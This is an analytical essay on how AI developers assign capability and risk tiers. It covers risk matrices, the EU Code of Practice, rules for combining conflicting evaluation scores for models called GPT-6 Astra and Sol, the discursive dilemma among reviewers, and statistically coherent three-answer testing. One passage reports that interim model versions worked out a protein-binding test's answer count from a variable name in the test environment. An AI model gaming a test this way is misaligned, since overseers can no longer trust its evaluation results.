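Glen Alleman gave another reply in a comment on the Eight to Late post, drawing on experience with crewed spaceflight. Alleman's program defined each level of both axes in specific engineering terms and looked up the colour without multiplying anything. The colours in such a matrix record a policy about which combinations need action. They can't contradict the products of the two axes because nobody claims that they represent them. A safety framework could do the same if it doesn't also present its bands as a ranking by expected harm.

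Logarithmic axes, on which each step multiplies likelihood or severity by a fixed factor, can improve on the matrices Cox criticised. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommends them because they separate hazards of very different sizes. Curves of equal risk become straight diagonals on these axes but still cut across square cells, so some risks are still ranked in the wrong order. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* found, in two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants in total, that logarithmic labels helped comprehension when the underlying scales weren't linear, but that matrices weren't always better than plain text.

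Taggart and Wilke fix a different problem, which arises when one hazard can occur at several levels of severity. For example, a forecast might give a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain, while the matrix requires at least 10% for a warning. No category reaches 10%, so the matrix gives no warning. Yet it does give one for a forecast of an 11% chance of moderate rain and nothing worse, which is clearly less threatening. Taggart and Wilke instead nest the categories as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme", ask for the likelihood of each, and issue the highest warning that any of these likelihoods triggers. The more threatening forecast then has a 27% chance of "moderate or worse" and gets at least the same warning as the other. A model that could enable both small and large cyberattacks should be rated the same way, because a single rating for "a severe attack"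 leaves out part of the risk.

### The Oxford memo's order of preference

In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for using numbers in AI risk tiers. Their June 2025 memo came out of an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. They define risk tiers as categories of expected harm, each with responses fixed in advance. Ideally, they would express each tier as an X% chance of Y harm, as the nuclear and aviation industries do.

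Caputo and colleagues see two practical advantages in quantifying risk. Developers can measure safeguards in the same units as the risk, and so find out whether a safeguard moves a system into a lower tier and at what cost. Regulators can add up the risk from several companies, which matters because society bears the total. Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is the most promising place to start, because it has established risk methods, organisations already report incidents, and minor AI-enabled attacks on weak systems will probably come before major ones on strong systems.

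Their own illustration shows how easily risk bands can rank risks in the wrong order. A minor harm with a likelihood of 85% and a serious harm with a likelihood of 1% could both count as acceptable, while at 95% and 5% both could count as unacceptable. A single cut-off on expected harm can produce all four labels only if the serious harm is between 17 and 95 times as bad as the minor one. If it's a thousand times as bad, the "acceptable" 1% chance carries more than ten times the expected harm of the "unacceptable" 95% chance. The figures are only examples, but developers should do this arithmetic before filling in a real table.

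Caputo and colleagues warn that for some risks, quantitative estimates come with "unacceptably large error bars". The severity of losing control of an AI system is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much, and damage to fundamental rights may not be quantifiable at all. In such cases they would use scenarios instead. Assessors would describe a representative set of harmful events, with the full event marking the top tier and partial versions of it marking lower ones. They would use tiers of capability only where scenarios also fail.

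They would add a safety buffer because even good estimates leave borderline cases. The buffer keeps a system out of the lower tier unless its risk is clearly below the cut-off, and it should grow with both the measurement error and the tier. If the theft's risk of 0.195 could be wrong by 0.3 in either direction, a buffer of that size would place it in High, whose cut-off is 0.45. Wide error bars therefore move nearly every risk into a higher band, so the bands separate fewer risks.

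### When capability stays fixed and risk moves

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic start with capabilities, which Caputo and colleagues would reach last. They do so mainly for practical reasons. A developer can test what a model does before release, but the chance that someone uses it for an attack depends on people outside the laboratory. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, observe that estimates for rare catastrophes may span a very broad range and give no clear cutoff. They also call capability an imperfect proxy for risk.

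We can see how imperfect by returning to Larch, the invented model with a score of 62. If each successful attack does $10 million in damage, expected damage is the number of attempts, times the share that get past Larch's safeguards, times the share of those that succeed against the target's defences, times $10 million. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Get past safeguards | Succeed against defences | Expected damage a year |
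|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 1,000 | 5% | 2% | $10 million |
| Public release after targets fix their flaws | 1,000 | 5% | 0.5% | $2.5 million |
| Public release after someone publishes a way round the safeguards | 1,000 | 50% | 2% | $100 million |
| Approved users only, with safeguards off | 5 | 100% | 2% | $1 million |

Larch is the same model in every row, so its capability verdict should also be the same, but the risk varies by a factor of 100. A developer with one cut-off at $5 million would put two of these situations in the upper band and two in the lower. A developer that publishes a risk band should therefore state its assumptions about release alongside it.

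The last row is easy to overlook. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that evaluations have largely concentrated on ordinary public release, although trusted access programs, which give selected users fuller access, can materially change a model's biological risk. Caputo and colleagues propose that developers reassess a released system when the threats around it change, for instance when a skilled new malicious group appears, even if the system's capabilities haven't changed.

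A capability threshold still depends on a judgment about risk, namely that a model with that ability would be too dangerous without more safeguards, given the likely users and defences when the threshold was set. Readers usually can't recover that judgment from the published text. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* 0% on one criterion, a fully quantitative risk tolerance, because the framework quantifies severe harm but gives no probability for any specific risk. If defences improve or collapse, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its thresholds are still appropriate.

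### What the EU Code requires

Caputo and colleagues wrote with a draft of the EU Code in mind. The final text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), appeared a month later. A company that signs the Code must define tiers of model capability for each systemic risk it identifies. It may also define them using the model's tendencies, estimates of risk or other metrics. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that the model hasn't reached. The company may use other acceptance criteria only where tiers don't suit the risk, and never for the risks that the Code itself specifies.

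Besides defining tiers, the signatory must explain how it uses them to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and justify why that method works. It must apply a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability, tests that missed some of what the model can do, and safeguards that users get around. It may proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model, and it must add safeguards and assess the risks again.

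The Code also requires an estimate of the probability and severity of each systemic risk. It leaves the format open, and its examples include a one-word score such as "moderate" and a matrix entry such as "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". It sets no conditions like Cox's, so a compliant report could include a matrix that ranks the outage above the theft.

A signatory therefore ends up with a capability tier and a risk estimate for the same model, and no fixed rule converts one into the other. A low tier beside a "critical" estimate isn't necessarily a contradiction, but it would be very hard to reconcile with the required justification. Two required parts of the signatory's report to the EU's AI Office should help a reviewer here: a comparison of the risk from the model at its full ability and the risk with safeguards in place, and a list of the foreseeable conditions under which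 the signatory's case for acceptability would no longer hold. A published way round Larch's safeguards would belong on that list.

Each signatory chooses how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees the timing as the main protection, because a signatory that has set its criteria in advance can't freely loosen them just before a release. The signatory can still amend its framework, but it must record how and why in a changelog and give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the change.

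Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's obligations are binding. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over and can't easily compare. Lena proposes a public taxonomy in which companies would disclose the definitions they chose, without being required to choose particular ones. GovAI finds that comparison is also difficult in biology because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Two companies could both report a "moderate" biological risk and mean amounts of expected harm that differ a hundredfold.

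## Combining several test results into one tier

Larch's developer started with a single test, but developers usually run several for each capability threshold. The results often conflict, so developers need an aggregation rule. Under the simplest rules, the capability threshold counts as reached if any test score is over its indicative threshold, if all of them are, or if some fixed number are. A developer can also average the scores, or ask experts to judge the evidence as a whole.

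Adding tests makes false alarms more likely if any one flag puts a model in the higher tier, and makes misses more likely if every test must flag it. Suppose each of four tests has a 10% chance of flagging a harmless model and a 10% chance of missing a dangerous one, and the errors are independent. The "any" rule then puts a harmless model in the higher tier 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴), and the "all" rule keeps a dangerous model out of it equally often. Requiring at least three of the four tests to flag the model gives a false alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 5%. Requiring at least two gives a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 0.4%.

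Counting how many scores cross their thresholds works well only when the tests' errors are independent, because independent errors seldom coincide. Tests that share a flaw, such as questions the model saw in training, go wrong together, so four of them provide little more evidence than one. A count also leaves out how far each score is from its threshold. An average includes that distance, but an excellent result on one test can then offset a poor result on another.

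The right way to combine test results depends on what the tests measure. If an attack requires two skills, a model with only one of them can't carry it out, however strong that skill is. If either skill is enough, a model with one has reached the capability threshold even if it does badly on the other. Counts and averages make most sense when the tests measure the same skill several times.

### Astra's biology scores

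OpenAI's tests for High capability in biology come close to that. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, gives results for four of them. All four concern laboratory troubleshooting and the practical knowledge that people normally gain by working in a lab. OpenAI considers the lack of this know-how one of the main obstacles for a novice.

| Test | Raw score | Refusals counted as successes | Indicative threshold |
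|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

The thresholds aren't equally demanding. For three of the tests, OpenAI sets the threshold at about the 80th percentile of expert scores. Only 12 experts took TroubleshootingBench, so its threshold is roughly the third-best score among them. For the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI uses the score of the experts' consensus, their most common answer to each question. A group's consensus usually scores higher than its typical member, so this threshold may well be the hardest to reach, but counting how many thresholds a model reaches gives all four tests the same weight.

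Astra's training makes it refuse some questions, and a refusal scores zero even if the model could have answered. OpenAI therefore also reports a score that counts every refusal as a success, as a conservative upper bound. Two tests exceed their thresholds on the raw scores, and three do on the adjusted scores.

The outcome depends on the tacit-knowledge test. Astra's percentages on its 60 multiple-choice questions work out to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or incomplete answers, and 6 wrong answers. To reach 80%, Astra would have needed to get 10 of the 16 right. It was right on 86% of the questions it answered, so it probably could have done this unless the refused questions were much harder than the rest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Applying that method to OpenAI's four tests also puts three over their thresholds and leaves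 ProtocolQA under.

When refusals count as successes, a model scores higher the more it refuses, and a model that refused everything would score 100%. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training. A developer that applied monotonicity to the adjusted scores would therefore rank models partly by how often they refuse.

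OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a cleaner method: testing a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI reported results from such a version on several of the biology tests for Critical. Running one on the tacit-knowledge test would show how many of the 16 questions Astra can answer.

### The same scores under different rules

OpenAI thinks the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated, meaning models score so high that the tests no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. It is considering retiring both. The table applies each rule to all four tests and then to the two that would remain.

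| Rule for reaching High | Four tests, raw | Four tests, adjusted | Two tests, raw | Two tests, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any test over | High | High | High | High |
| All tests over | Below High | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| More than half over | Below High (2 of 4) | High (3 of 4) | Below High (1 of 2) | Below High (1 of 2) |
| Average of score ÷ threshold is over 1 | High (1.17) | High (1.44) | High (1.28) | High (1.44) |
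| Average share of the remaining range is over 0 | Below High (−0.14) | High (0.30) | High (0.04) | High (0.14) |

The last two rows are both equally weighted averages, but on different scales. One divides each score by its threshold. The other divides the gap between score and threshold by the distance from the threshold to 100%. Astra's raw shortfall of 17 points in tacit knowledge counts heavily on the second scale because that threshold is only 20 points below 100%. Both scales are defensible, but they give opposite verdicts on the raw scores, so a developer who picks the scale after seeing the results is in effect picking the tier.

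The developer has similar, though limited, freedom in choosing the weights. On the first scale, with adjusted scores, ProtocolQA would need about 80% of the total weight for Astra's average to fall below the threshold.

Dropping the two tests changes the adjusted verdict under "more than half" from High to below High, although nothing about Astra has changed. This is a bad reason to lower the tier, because a saturated test is poor at ranking the best models but "can still confirm that a model has reached a capability level", according to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a security company's account of its own test suite. A developer who retires each test once models beat it and counts only the remaining tests will tend to lower the tier as models improve. The developer can avoid this by keeping a test's result as evidence after it stops using the test to compare new models.

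OpenAI applied none of these fixed rules. It treated Astra as High as a precaution, citing the three tests out of four, expert attempts to misuse the model, outside testing and earlier laboratory studies, and said further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. Astra fell short of the separate Critical threshold for biology on all four current tests, so every rule in the table would give the same answer as OpenAI's experts.

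Judgment has an advantage over a formula when a test turns out to be faulty, because a formula keeps counting the test's scores until someone rewrites it. In one of the older tests for Critical, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, without knowing how many there were. OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and found that some interim versions of the model had worked out the number from the name of a variable in the test environment. OpenAI retired the test partly for that reason.

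The drawback is that nobody outside the company can predict or check the verdict. For instance, OpenAI doesn't specify whether the Safety Advisory Group can clear a model without further study if a single test exceeds its indicative threshold. Readers would want to know this for split results like Astra's.

### GPT-6 Sol and the missing half question

GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September, shows how little readers can infer from the phrase "three out of four". OpenAI also treats Sol as High in biology, though only two of its four published scores are over their thresholds. Sol scored 50.6% in virology troubleshooting, 44.4% on ProtocolQA, 79.2% in tacit knowledge and 45.3% on TroubleshootingBench. The tacit-knowledge score is less than one point below its 80% threshold, a gap of about half a question on a 60-question test.

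OpenAI doesn't say whether the scores in Sol's table are raw or adjusted for refusals. If they are raw, one refusal on the tacit-knowledge test would be enough to raise the adjusted score above 80%, and Sol would have three tests out of four, like Astra. If they are already adjusted, Sol has two.

The scores are probably adjusted to count refusals as successes, a practice OpenAI also describes in earlier system cards. On a separate set of biology questions with both harmless and harmful uses, Sol responded safely to 98% of the prompts and Astra to 97%, which suggests that Sol refuses about as readily as Astra. Astra's refusals affected 16 tacit-knowledge questions, but if Sol's 79.2% were a raw score, Sol could have refused at most 12, even with no mistakes. This isn't proof, because the two sets of questions differ. Labeling the scores in the table as raw or adjusted would have settled the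 question.

If the scores are adjusted, "more than half" would make Astra High and Sol below High, so it can't be the rule behind both verdicts. "Any" fits both, as does "at least two". Both averages also put Sol over the line, since a near miss costs an average very little. OpenAI's verdicts don't contradict each other, because it never adopted a fixed count and had already treated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. (It did state a rule for the smaller GPT-6 Luna, whose tests for Critical it skipped because Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for High.)

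A strict count would have been hard to defend here anyway, because a three-out-of-four rule would put Sol in different tiers at 79.2% and 80.8%. With 60 questions, the standard error of a score near 80% is about five points, so those two scores are practically the same result.

### Did Irregular contradict OpenAI on Astra?

OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity based on automated tests and long trials run by its own experts. In the trials, the experts gave Astra a goal, standard research tools and the source code of widely used, hardened software. They supervised for safety but contributed no ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, and built a complete working exploit for each.

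Astra took 29 hours to achieve its first success against the browser, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official version. These trials helped settle the question that OpenAI had left open in August.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results that look less alarming. The company's FrontierCyber suite gives models a fixed goal on real software and devices, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

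| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular added that Astra did not successfully attack any "fully hardened" target. OpenAI includes the same finding in its system card, in the chapter where it declares Astra Critical.

Astra's total of 86, or 38%, is little help in choosing a tier, because no FrontierCyber score corresponds to Critical. The difficulty bands are also imprecise. Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty before any model attempts it, and both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Irregular therefore judges capability across the whole suite rather than from single challenges.

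The Elite band contained only seven challenges. A model with a 20% chance of solving each would fail all seven about a fifth of the time (0.8⁷ = 0.21), so a score of zero does not rule out some ability at that level.

Comparisons with older results also need care. In its July system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported that the model had solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, or 10%. On the version of the suite that Irregular used for Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15% and Astra solved 38%. That is a gain of about two and a half times, but comparing Astra's score with the July figure would make it look fourfold. Irregular warns that results are comparable only on the same version of the suite and at the same time, because the real software changes over time and previously secret flaws become public.

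The apparent conflict arises mostly from the word "hardened". OpenAI describes targets as "reasonably hardened" in its definition of High and "hardened" in its definition of Critical, while Irregular writes "fully hardened". None of these phrases specifies which protections a target must have.

In its July card, OpenAI ruled out Critical for GPT-5.6 Sol partly because the model couldn't produce critical-severity exploits for "widely deployed, hardened software projects" in their standard configurations. OpenAI therefore seems to call well-defended software "hardened" as people normally use it. The official browser release meets that description, though "fully hardened" may be a stricter standard. One of Astra's browser successes at Irregular wouldn't count under either standard because a major protection was switched off.

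Even if both companies mean the same thing, their findings are compatible, because Astra could have broken through the defences of OpenAI's targets and failed against Irregular's. Test results are only lower bounds, so a failure in one set-up doesn't cancel a success in another.

Irregular's result does bear on the definition's zero-day branch, which requires exploits for "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's summary of its finding follows this branch, but its published account of the expert trials describes two targets. No attack on Irregular's fully hardened targets succeeded. If those targets resemble the two in OpenAI's account, this is evidence that the "many" requirement isn't met. The definition's other branch, about novel attack strategies, doesn't require many targets, but OpenAI hasn't said that it relied on that branch.

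OpenAI had good reason to withhold the product names and configurations, because some systems may still be unpatched. Without those details, outsiders can confirm a large jump in ability but not that Astra meets every part of the definition. Publishing a description of "hardened" and a minimum number of targets would help them check, without giving attackers useful information.

### When reviewers accept the reasons and reject the tier

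Expert judgment usually involves several experts, whose opinions must also be combined. Suppose Larch's developer creates a tier that requires a model to meet two conditions. The model must find new flaws without human help and be able to exploit them in hardened systems. Three reviewers read the evidence and vote.

| | Finds new flaws unaided | Exploits them in hardened systems | Tier reached |
|---|---|---|---|
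| Reviewer A | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer B | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each reviewer's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the tier that follows from them. If the developer publishes the bottom row, its report will contradict itself.

Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) recount that two of these scholars, Kornhauser and Sager, admitted to having "no clear understanding of how a court should proceed". The philosopher Philip Pettit recognised that the problem affects many kinds of groups and named it the discursive dilemma.

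Changing the size of the majority doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved that any voting procedure that meets three modest conditions will sometimes leave the group with opinions that are incomplete, contradict each other, or omit something that follows from them. First, the procedure must accept any combination of individual opinions, as long as each person's opinions are complete and logically consistent. Second, it must give the same result if two people swap opinions. Third, the group's view of a statement must depend only on the votes on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

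One remedy is to vote on each condition and derive the tier from the results. This premise-first method puts Larch in the tier. The published reasons then always support the label, but the label can contradict what most, or even all, of the reviewers think. List and Pettit give the example of three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Each rejects a different one of the three reasons needed to justify the sacrifice, so all three oppose it. But each reason is still accepted by two of the three employees, so the premise-first method approves the sacrifice.

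In the conclusion-first method, reviewers vote only on the tier, which keeps Larch out of the tier. The verdict then matches what most reviewers believe, but the group has no agreed reasons for it. The developer could publish each reviewer's reasoning separately, but it shouldn't present majority findings on the two conditions as the group's explanation.

For a tier that requires both conditions, premise-first is the more cautious method. Anyone who votes for the tier must accept both conditions, so a majority for the tier guarantees a majority for each condition. Premise-first therefore puts a model in the tier whenever conclusion-first would.

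When either condition is enough, as in OpenAI's definition of Critical for cybersecurity, conclusion-first voting is the more cautious method. Suppose one reviewer thinks a model meets only the zero-day condition, another thinks it meets only the novel-attack condition, and a third thinks it meets neither. Two of the three reviewers think the model is Critical, so conclusion-first voting would rate it Critical, but premise-first voting would clear it because each condition gets only one vote. A developer that wants to err on the side of caution therefore needs premise-first voting for tiers that require both conditions and conclusion-first voting for tiers that require only one, and should choose these methods before the reviewers have seen any results.

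List and Pettit also consider requiring more than a simple majority. With three statements to vote on, a group's judgments are guaranteed to be consistent if it endorses only statements that more than two-thirds of its members accept. A panel of three would have to be unanimous, and Larch's reviewers do not all agree on any of the statements. The tier would therefore depend on the default the developer would still need for undecided cases.

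Another way to avoid the contradiction is to let one person make the final decision, since one person's opinions can be consistent where a majority's are not. OpenAI's leadership has a similar role, but the contradiction can return if it adopts the Safety Advisory Group's findings on the conditions while using its own view of the tier.

Some panels never face the dilemma. If an odd number of reviewers can be lined up in a single order so that, on every statement, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no, the majority always agrees with the reviewer in the middle. That reviewer's opinions are consistent, so the majority's are too. This happens when reviewers differ only in how much evidence they demand. It's less likely on a panel of specialists, where the expert on finding flaws may doubt one condition and the expert on defences may doubt the other.

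## Handling results that neither reach nor rule out a threshold

However a developer combines its test results, some models will be too close to a threshold, or too little tested, for anyone to tell which side they are on. A framework that allows only "reached" and "not reached" forces the developer to pick one anyway. If the developer picks separately for each tier, the verdicts for two tiers can contradict each other.

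Alder is another invented model. Its developer rates a model High if it can solve more than 50% of a certain kind of hacking task, and Critical if it can solve more than 70%. The developer uses 20 tasks to test for High, and Alder solves 13. The developer uses 400 similar tasks to test for Critical, because a mistake there would be worse, and Alder solves 300.

Any set of tasks is a sample, so the developer calculates a 95% confidence interval for each result, using a method whose intervals contain the true success rate 95% of the time. For 13 out of 20, the interval is about 43% to 82%. It includes 50%, so the developer hasn't shown that Alder is High. For 300 out of 400, the interval is about 71% to 79%. It is above 70%, so the developer has shown that Alder is Critical. The developer therefore reports "Critical reached, High not shown".

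Both calculations are correct, but a model that solves more than 70% of these tasks also solves more than 50% of them. The 400 tasks are therefore evidence for both tiers, and the developer has used them for only one. If the framework then turns "not shown" into "below High", the labels contradict each other.

Tests can often show that a model reaches Critical without showing that it reaches High, even though any model that reaches Critical must also reach High. Showing High takes at least 15 successes out of 20, and showing Critical takes at least 298 out of 400. A model with a true success rate of 75% has a 38% chance of falling short on the first test and a 61% chance of succeeding on the second, so it would get this contradictory result nearly a quarter of the time.

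A single data set can also lead a developer to declare a model Critical but not High. *Logical consistency in simultaneous statistical test procedures* (Izbicki and Esteves, 2015) gives an example, which we translate into tiers here. Suppose High means a success rate over 60% and Critical means a rate over 70%. The developer starts out thinking every success rate is equally likely, then sees the model succeed at one task. The probability that the model is High is now 64%, and the probability that it is Critical is 51%. If the developer requires a probability of two-thirds to declare High but only one-half to declare Critical, it will declare only Critical.

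Esteves, Izbicki and colleagues (2016) proved in *The Logical Consistency of Simultaneous Agnostic Hypothesis Tests* that probability cut-offs are sure to avoid this problem, whatever the starting beliefs, only if the narrower claim needs at least as high a probability as the broader one. Critical is the narrower claim here, so its cut-off should be at least as high. A developer that wants to be more careful about Critical, because missing a Critical model is the worse mistake, should apply the safeguards on weaker evidence without lowering the standard of proof for the finding.

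Standard tests on real data also produce pairs of results that can't both be true. Izbicki and Esteves reanalysed a genetic study of 188 people with methamphetamine use disorder and 105 without it. At the 10% significance level, the tests showed a difference between the groups in how common each variant of a gene was, but no difference in how common each pair of variants was. Each person carries a pair, so the frequencies of the pairs determine the frequencies of the variants, and the first difference can't exist without the second.

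### Repairing the pair

The statistician K. R. Gabriel called the missing requirement coherence in *Simultaneous Test Procedures* (1969). If one hypothesis implies another, anyone who rejects the second must also reject the first. This applies the nesting rule to findings instead of definitions. For example, "Alder is below High" implies "Alder is below Critical", so a developer that rejects the second statement, and so declares Alder Critical, must also reject the first and declare it High as well.

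Closed testing is one way to guarantee consistent tiers. The developer rejects a hypothesis only if separate tests reject both it and every hypothesis that implies it. If Alder is below High, it is also below Critical, so the developer would have to pass the test for High as well to declare Alder Critical. The results on the 20 tasks don't show that Alder is High, so the developer withdraws the Critical finding and reports that it has shown neither tier.

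Fixed-sequence testing gives the same answer in this case. The developer sets the order of the tests in advance and stops at the first one that doesn't show the model has reached that test's tier. A developer that starts with High stops after the 20 tasks and never uses the other 400. The method is popular because each test can use the full error allowance. This is possible because a model below High can cause a false alarm only by getting past the first test.

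Both methods make the report coherent by ignoring the better evidence. This is dangerous in a safety framework because a developer could keep a Critical model out of both tiers by making the High test too small to be conclusive.

The developer can instead keep the Critical finding and add the High finding that follows from it. Izbicki and Esteves cite a proof that any incoherent procedure has a coherent replacement that keeps all the original findings, sometimes adds more, and has the same chance of making at least one false finding. In Alder's case, the added High finding would be false only if Alder were below High, and then the Critical finding already in the report would be false too.

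If the two sets of tasks are alike, the developer can also pool them. Alder solved 313 of the 420 tasks, which gives an interval of about 70.1% to 78.5%, above both marks. If the tasks aren't alike, the pair may be possible after all, because a model could solve over 70% of one kind of task and under 50% of a harder kind. The developer would then have to check whether any model that meets its definition of Critical also meets its definition of High.

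### Why two answers are not enough

Coherence, which Izbicki and Esteves call monotonicity, is one of four properties they examined for tests with two possible answers. In these tests, a claim that the tester doesn't reject counts as accepted.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Coherence | If A implies B, rejecting B means rejecting A |
| Invertibility | Rejecting A means accepting "not A", and the reverse |
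| Union consonance | Rejecting A and rejecting B means rejecting "A or B" |
| Intersection consonance | Accepting A and accepting B means accepting "A and B" |

Ordinary significance tests fail invertibility. With 13 successes out of 20, the developer can't reject either "Alder solves at most 50%" or "Alder solves more than 50%". It will report "High not shown" if it starts by assuming the model is safe, and "High not ruled out" if it starts by assuming the model is dangerous. If the framework allows only two answers, the first report becomes "below High" and the second becomes "High", so the tier depends on where the burden of proof lies.

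A rule that accepts a claim whenever it is more likely than not violates union consonance. OpenAI's definition of Critical in cybersecurity has two branches, and meeting either is enough. Suppose the evidence gives a 30% chance that a model meets only the first branch, a 30% chance that it meets only the second, and a 40% chance that it meets neither. The developer would reject each branch, because each has a 30% chance of being met, but would still conclude that the model is Critical, because the chance that it meets one of them is 60%. This inconsistency can arise for one person with consistent probabilities, as well as for the group of reviewers in the discursive dilemma.

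Izbicki and Esteves proved that, under mild technical conditions, taking a single best estimate and accepting whatever is true of it is the only two-answer procedure that has all four properties for infinite as well as finite collections of claims. The result is essentially the same if only three of the properties are required, or just the two kinds of consonance, as long as the tester always accepts what must be true and rejects what can't be. If the properties need to hold only for finite collections, other procedures exist in theory, but Izbicki and Esteves conclude that nobody can construct one in practice.

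Assigning tiers by best estimate keeps the labels consistent but ignores how much evidence the developer has. Alder's estimated rate from the 20 tasks is 65%, which makes it High and below Critical. It would get the same labels after 13,000 successes in 20,000 tasks.

### Adding "undecided"

In 1976 the statistician Jerzy Neyman briefly proposed a third answer, to remain in doubt. Esteves and colleagues worked out how this option affects consistency. The tester first computes one region of plausible values, such as a confidence interval. The tester then accepts a claim if it holds throughout the region, rejects it if it holds nowhere in the region, and leaves it undecided if it holds in only part. With the developer's original thresholds of 50% and 70%, the rule gives six possible results.

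| Interval for the success rate | High (over 50%) | Critical (over 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| 71% to 79% | Reached | Reached |
| 60% to 75% | Reached | Undecided |
| 55% to 65% | Reached | Ruled out |
| 43% to 82% | Undecided | Undecided |
| 45% to 60% | Undecided | Ruled out |
| 30% to 45% | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Two tiers with three possible answers each give nine pairs, and the three missing pairs are impossible. For example, a single interval can't show that Critical has been reached but leave High undecided. Alder's original report went wrong because the developer used a different interval for each tier.

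Esteves and colleagues proved that a three-answer procedure is fully consistent, meaning it has all four properties in their strictest form, if and only if it uses one region in this way. The result assumes that every possible value of the unknown quantity can be tested as a claim. The best-estimate method is the special case in which the region is a single point.

The method also limits both false alarms and misses. Ordinary tests limit only false alarms, as Coscrato, Izbicki and Stern (2018) point out in *Agnostic tests can control the type I and type II errors simultaneously*. With a 95% interval, the developer can wrongly declare a tier reached or wrongly rule one out only if the interval excludes the true success rate. The chance of any such mistake is therefore at most 5%, however many tiers there are.

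Reviewers who give probabilities instead of intervals can come close to full consistency. Suppose they call a claim reached when its probability is above a cut-off, and ruled out when the probability that it is false is above the same cut-off. Esteves and colleagues showed that a cut-off above two-thirds prevents outright contradictions among any two claims and their combinations. For n claims, the cut-off has to be above n/(n + 1), so 90% is enough for eight claims.

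With more claims, conclusions can contradict each other again. For example, a model might have at most one of 12 possible ways to attack, each with a probability of 8%. If reviewers accept any claim that is at least 90% likely, they would rule out each way individually, at 92%, but also conclude, at 96%, that the model could attack.

More testing doesn't always remove the undecided cases. A model that solves 55% of tasks needs roughly 380 of them before its interval is likely to lie entirely above a 50% threshold, and one that solves 51% needs almost 10,000. Coscrato and colleagues proved that if a tester keeps tightening the limits on both kinds of error as the sample grows, some borderline value will almost certainly remain undecided. This holds whenever the possible values form a continuous range, as success rates do, and the chance of each answer changes smoothly along it. A framework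 therefore needs a permanent rule for undecided models and can't assume that better tests will resolve them all.

Coscrato and colleagues propose guaranteeing against misses only when the true value is far enough over the threshold to matter. Alder's developer could promise not to clear any model with a success rate over 55%, and accept that it will sometimes clear one between 50% and 55%. The developer should disclose this in advance, because it effectively raises the threshold.

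The interval accounts only for random variation in which tasks were chosen. If a model refuses the tasks or lacks the right tools, its whole interval shifts down, and the developer may confidently rule out a tier that the model has reached. To rule out a tier, the developer therefore needs both a large enough sample and evidence that the testers elicited the model's full ability.

### A finding and a precaution

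*Logically-consistent hypothesis testing and the hexagon of oppositions* (Stern, Esteves and colleagues, 2019) describes how three answers generate weaker statements that combine two of them. The phrases companies use fit this scheme well.

| Phrase | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|
| Reached | The evidence shows that the model is over the threshold |
| Ruled out | The evidence shows that it is under the threshold |
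| Undecided | The evidence shows neither |
| Cannot be ruled out | Reached or undecided |
| Not shown | Ruled out or undecided |
| Treated as reached | The developer applies the safeguards, whatever the finding |

When a model's results neither reach nor rule out a threshold, a company can truthfully report either that the model reaching it "cannot be ruled out" or that this was "not shown." The two phrases sound like opposites but describe the same evidence, so a company can choose the first to seem careful or the second to make its model seem safe.

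The last row of the table, "treated as High", is a decision, so no evidence can show that it is false, although evidence can make the precaution unnecessary. Under the logic of tiers, the release rule required safeguards for a model that had reached High. With precautionary designations, the rule has to cover every model for which the developer hasn't ruled out High.

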